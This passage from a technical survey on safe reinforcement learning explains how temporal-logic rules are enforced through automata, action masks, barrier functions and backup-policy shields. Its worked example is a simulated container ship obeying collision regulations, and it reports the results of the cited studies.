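q′ = Δ(q, L(s′)),

where L(s′) lists the facts that hold in the new state, such as "the other car has left", and Δ is the automaton's transition table. In the enlarged state space, the rule is again a matter of staying out of certain states, namely all pairs in which q is "violated". The safety function becomes φ((s, q), a), and the induction from the safety proof works as before.

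*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses this construction for all regular safety properties, meaning those whose violations a finite automaton can recognise. These include every safety requirement in linear temporal logic. As before, the agent must also observe the automaton's state. Deadlines make the automaton larger because it has to count steps. In one example, a submarine must surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver, which requires 31 automaton states, so a model with 1,000 states would grow to 31,000.

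When there are finitely many states and actions, a program can solve a safety game on the enlarged model or calculate risks by model checking. The computation grows polynomially with the model's size.

Temporal requirements are harder to enforce in continuous spaces, where each automaton state needs its own set of safe states and the system must remain safe when the automaton switches. For example, a car 5 m before a junction at 10 m/s is safe while no other vehicle has right of way, but if one with right of way appears, the car can no longer stop in time. Krasowski describes combining temporal logic and reinforcement learning seamlessly in continuous spaces as an open research problem.

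### From the collision regulations to formulas

In *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*, Krasowski and Althoff (2024) enforce rules of this kind for a simulated 175 m container ship. The ship has to follow the COLREGS, the international regulations for preventing collisions at sea.

The study covers encounters between two motor vessels without other obstacles. With three vessels, the regulations can impose conflicting duties on one of them, such as keeping its course for the second vessel and turning away from the third, and they do not specify how to resolve the conflict.

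There are three types of encounter: crossing, head-on and overtaking. A give-way vessel has to turn, while a stand-on vessel has to keep its course and speed. In a head-on encounter, both vessels give way.

Krasowski and Althoff had to define the legal text's terms numerically to turn it into formulas. Two ships are on a collision course if, at roughly their present courses and speeds, they would pass within two ship lengths of each other in the next 420 seconds. Our ship has to give way in a crossing if the other ship is on a collision course, lies between 5 and 112.5 degrees to the right of our bow, and is heading towards our left.

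The formulas use metric temporal logic, which adds time limits to the operators. With the study's parameters, the crossing rule is

G(lasting crossing → (F[0, 130] right turn ∧ F[60, 200] no collision course)).

The numbers in square brackets are seconds. If the crossing is likely to last at least 60 seconds, our ship must turn right by at least 20 degrees within 130 seconds. The collision course must also end between 60 and 200 seconds from now. The formulas for head-on encounters and overtaking have the same structure.

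The stand-on rule is

G(stand-on → (no turn U no longer stand-on)),

where "no turn" allows a change of course of less than 10 degrees. A last rule requires an emergency manoeuvre whenever a collision is imminent, until the danger is over. The emergency rule has the highest priority and the stand-on rule the lowest.

### The statechart and the manoeuvre search

A statechart, which is a type of automaton, records which rule applies. Krasowski and Althoff prove that no two of the encounter types can apply at once and that following the statechart satisfies all the formulas in their order of priority. The agent normally chooses from 49 actions, which combine seven accelerations with seven turning rates. The mask depends on the state of the statechart:

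| State | Permitted actions |
|---|---|
| No conflict | All 49 |
| Stand-on | Keep course and speed |
| Head-on or crossing | Verified turns to the right |
| Overtaking | Verified turns to one side, depending on the other ship's heading |
| Emergency | The emergency manoeuvre |

To verify a turn, a program simulates it for 40 seconds, assuming that the other ship keeps its course and speed. The turn passes if the two ships stay far enough apart during the manoeuvre and are no longer on a collision course at the end. If the turn fails, the program extends the manoeuvre by another 40 seconds, either by turning further or by going straight at a constant or increasing speed. The search stops when it finds a manoeuvre that works or reaches 200 seconds. Once the ship goes straight, it cannot turn again within that manoeuvre, which keeps the number of combinations small.

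Suppose our ship and another are on perpendicular courses, both moving at 6 m/s and 2,520 m from the point where their paths cross. They would collide in 420 seconds. The other ship is 45 degrees to the right of our bow, so our ship has to give way. If it turns right at 0.012 rad/s for 40 seconds, its course changes by about 27 degrees, and the ships will pass about 800 m apart.

The agent chooses one of the verified turns and must follow it for at least 40 seconds. It can then choose only among continuations that the program has verified.

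The proof covers every action the search returns, but it does not show that the search always finds one. Krasowski and Althoff write that engineers must tune the time limits by hand so that the rules can be satisfied, and they leave a proof of satisfiability to future work. The general safety proposition guarantees that a verified action is always available, but this has not yet been proven for the give-way rules.

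### When the other ship breaks the rules

The manoeuvre search relies on the other ship keeping its course, so a separate check detects emergencies. It uses set-based prediction to find every position the other ship could reach in the next 180 seconds, assuming a speed of up to 10 m/s and an acceleration of up to 0.045 m/s² in any direction. By then, the other ship could be about 730 m from where its present course would take it. If the predicted region overlaps our ship's path at constant course and speed, the statechart switches to the emergency state.

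The emergency controller then takes over and is allowed to turn and accelerate harder than the agent. It normally steers behind the other ship. If the other ship approaches from ahead, our ship first turns by 90 degrees, because steering for the other ship's stern would bring the two head-on. If the other ship approaches from behind and is still far away, a short acceleration may be enough.

If the other ship breaks the rules, the proof guarantees that our ship switches to the emergency manoeuvre, but not that it avoids a collision. The regulations require a ship to minimise the risk then, but they don't define what this means, so there is no formal requirement to verify. They also don't define a state in which a ship is safe for all time, as a car is when it stands behind another car in its lane.

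### Results at sea

Krasowski and Althoff generated 2,000 critical encounters and used 600 for testing. They also extracted 49 from one month of ship movements recorded off the US coast. They trained ten agents of each type with PPO. The "rule reward" agents received a penalty based on the other ship's position and speed, a common way to encourage compliance with the regulations.

| Agent | Reached the goal | Collided | Rule violations per episode | Emergency steps |
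|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Generated encounters** | | | | |
| No mask, ordinary reward | 86.8% | 3.13% | 2.65 | – |
| No mask, rule reward | 90.7% | 2.85% | 2.24 | – |
| Mask added after training, ordinary reward | 44.0% | 0% | 0 | 10.1% |
| Mask added after training, rule reward | 47.6% | 0% | 0 | 10.0% |
| Trained with mask | 86.3% | 0% | 0 | 6.2% |
| **Recorded encounters** | | | | |
| No mask, ordinary reward | 83.1% | 0.41% | 0.75 | – |
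| No mask, rule reward | 84.7% | 0.41% | 0.82 | – |
| Mask added after training, ordinary reward | 78.3% | 0% | 0 | 2.4% |
| Mask added after training, rule reward | 82.4% | 0% | 0 | 1.8% |
| Trained with mask | 78.2% | 0% | 0 | 3.0% |

The masked agents also had no collisions or rule violations during training, while the unmasked agents collided in about 5 percent of episodes throughout.

In the generated encounters, adding the mask after training roughly halved the success rate. In Krasowski's highway study, by contrast, agents did equally well whether they got the mask before or after training. At sea, the mask can control the ship for several minutes and take it to places the agent rarely visited in training. The recorded encounters were less critical, so the mask intervened less and it mattered little when the mask was added, with no statistically significant differences between the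 masked agents.

There were no collisions in 6,000 runs of the generated encounters, which is good evidence that the emergency controller works in these situations. The other ship always kept a nearly constant course, so it broke the rules whenever it was supposed to give way, but it never turned suddenly towards the agent. The recorded encounters are much weaker evidence, because even without a mask there were only two collisions in 490 runs (0.41 percent).

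### Staying close to a verified controller

The mask for the ship needs a short list of actions. Krasowski, Akella and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees Satisfying Temporal Logic Specifications*, propose a method for continuous actions that does not check individual actions during operation. It starts with a controller u that already follows the rules but may be slow, and has three steps:

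1. Test the controller while adding random changes from a small set E to its actions.
2. Train an agent that can choose any action u(s) + e, with e in E.
3. Test the trained agent in the same way.

The rules are written in signal temporal logic, which gives each run a score for how clearly it satisfies the formula. A negative score means a violation. For example, the score for "stay below 2 m/s" can be the smallest value of 2 m/s minus the speed during the run.

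If 50 randomly chosen runs all satisfy the formula, the method gives 92.3 percent confidence that at least 95 percent of all runs do. If more than 5 percent of runs were violations, the chance of seeing none in 50 would be below 0.95⁵⁰, or 7.7 percent. A violation rate of up to 5 percent is far too high for most safety-critical systems. Showing with 95 percent confidence that at least 99.9 percent of runs are safe would take about 3,000 runs without a violation.

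The third step is necessary because the first covers only random changes, and a trained agent may systematically choose dangerous ones. For the same reason, the method gives no firm guarantee while the agent is still learning.

In the test that Krasowski reprints, a wheeled robot had to reach a goal and turn away from a moving obstacle in a prescribed direction. The agent could change the controller's speed by at most 0.002 m/s and its turning rate by at most 0.01 rad/s. Both the original controller and the trained agent passed the 50-run test. Over 200 runs, the average score, which here also rewarded progress towards the goal, rose from 0.76 to 0.78. The standard deviations were above 0.3, so chance could explain the difference. The method needs no verification during operation, so it also ran on a physical robot without code optimisation.

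### Barrier functions from an automaton

Li and Belta (2019) use projection in *Temporal Logic Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Control Barrier Functions*. They translate a temporal logic formula into an automaton with trap states, from which the agent can no longer satisfy the formula. For each automaton state, they find the conditions that would lead to a trap state and turn them into barrier functions.

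Suppose a robot must visit region C before it enters A or B. At first, the barrier functions require the robot to stay outside the circles around A and B:

h_A = |s − s_A| − ρ and h_B = |s − s_B| − ρ,

where s_A and s_B are the centres of the circles and ρ is their radius. When the robot reaches C, the automaton changes state and both constraints disappear. A quadratic program finds a small correction to the agent's action that satisfies the current constraints.

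The program can also include a soft constraint that steers the robot towards the next region it has to visit. The program relaxes this constraint if it conflicts with a barrier.

The logic in the paper excludes the operator "always", so that a finite run can satisfy any formula. The designer can supply permanent constraints as separate barrier functions or use "until" to make them hold only until a condition is met. In the experiment, for example, a simulated robot had to stay in a channel until it reached its last goal.

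The barrier functions kept the robot inside the channel throughout training. Agents trained with them also succeeded more often afterwards, because agents trained without them had sometimes learned to leave the channel to get around obstacles. Without a learned policy, the robot could get stuck at the edge of the channel when the nearest goal lay outside it, but the trained agent learned to choose another goal.

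The guarantee did not cover two moving obstacles because their movements were unknown, so the agent had to learn to avoid them from rewards. The method can therefore enforce the order in which a robot visits fixed regions, but not the crossing rule for ships, which depends on another vessel's movement.

### Replacement by a learned backup policy

RECREG applies action replacement to the enlarged state (s, q). Goodall and Belardinelli train two policies at once, one to earn reward and a backup policy to make a violation as unlikely as possible. The shield calculates how likely a violation would be if the agent took its proposed action and the backup policy controlled every later step. If this probability is below the limit εₜ for step t, the system executes the proposed action. Otherwise the backup policy acts.

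The limits for all steps add up to at most ε, the permitted risk for the whole run. With ε = 0.05 and 100 steps, each step could have a limit of 0.0005. This prevents the agent from using all of ε repeatedly, but it is very cautious. In the earlier shortcut example, equal limits for the three steps would forbid even the one shortcut that is acceptable. Goodall and Belardinelli therefore also describe a less cautious version, which subtracts only the immediate risk of each step from what remains of ε.

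Rejected proposals get a value of zero in the learning update. Since all rewards are at least zero, this is the lowest possible value, so the agent has no incentive to keep making unsafe proposals.

The guarantee depends on what is known about the environment:

| Mode | What the designer knows | When the guarantee applies |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | All transition probabilities | From the start of training |
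| Model-based | No probabilities; the program estimates them | With high probability, after enough visits to every state and action |
| Model-free | No probabilities; the program estimates the risk directly | Only once learning has converged |

The number of visits needed grows with (H/ε′)² · |S|, where H is the number of steps the program looks ahead, ε′ is the tolerance for errors in the risk and |S| is the number of states. With H = 30, ε′ = 0.01 and 100 states, this is 900 million visits for each state and action, before constant and logarithmic factors. The guarantee in this mode is therefore mainly of theoretical interest, although the method may work well with much less data.

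Goodall and Belardinelli compared RECREG's exact mode with the shield that carries a risk budget in the agent's state. RECREG earned more reward on all four tasks (26.3 against 19.0 on a grid world called ColourBomb, for example). In theory, the budget shield can allow better policies, but learning is harder because the agent must choose budgets as well as actions. Both methods met the required safety level on every task, apart from small shortfalls that sampling error could explain.

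A version with neural networks played *Seaquest* from images, with the 30-step rule as one of two requirements. It received more reward than the competing methods and had a low violation rate, but the low rate isn't guaranteed because the method predicts violations with a learned model of the game.

### Which corrections work with such rules

All three corrections have worked with requirements over time, but under different conditions.

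| Method | Correction | States | Actions | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alshiekh and colleagues | Replacement or masking | Finite abstraction | Finite list | Hard |
| Krasowski and Althoff | Masking | Continuous | Finite list | Hard for the formal rules, none against collisions in emergencies |
| Krasowski, Akella and colleagues | Limits around a verified controller, similar to masking | Continuous | Continuous | Probabilistic, for the finished policy |
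| Li and Belta | Projection | Continuous | Continuous | Barrier constraints for fixed regions |
| Goodall and Belardinelli | Replacement | Finite | Finite list | Probabilistic |

Among these methods, only the mask for ships gives hard guarantees for timed rules in a continuous state space with another moving vehicle. A replacement method could also give these guarantees by executing one of the verified turns the program has found whenever the agent proposes something else.

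Projection is harder because the permitted actions may be separate manoeuvres. The closest action to a forbidden left turn may be to go straight, which is also forbidden. Krasowski and Althoff suggest computing sets of states that comply with the rules and projecting continuous actions so that the ship stays within those sets, but they have not yet tested this.
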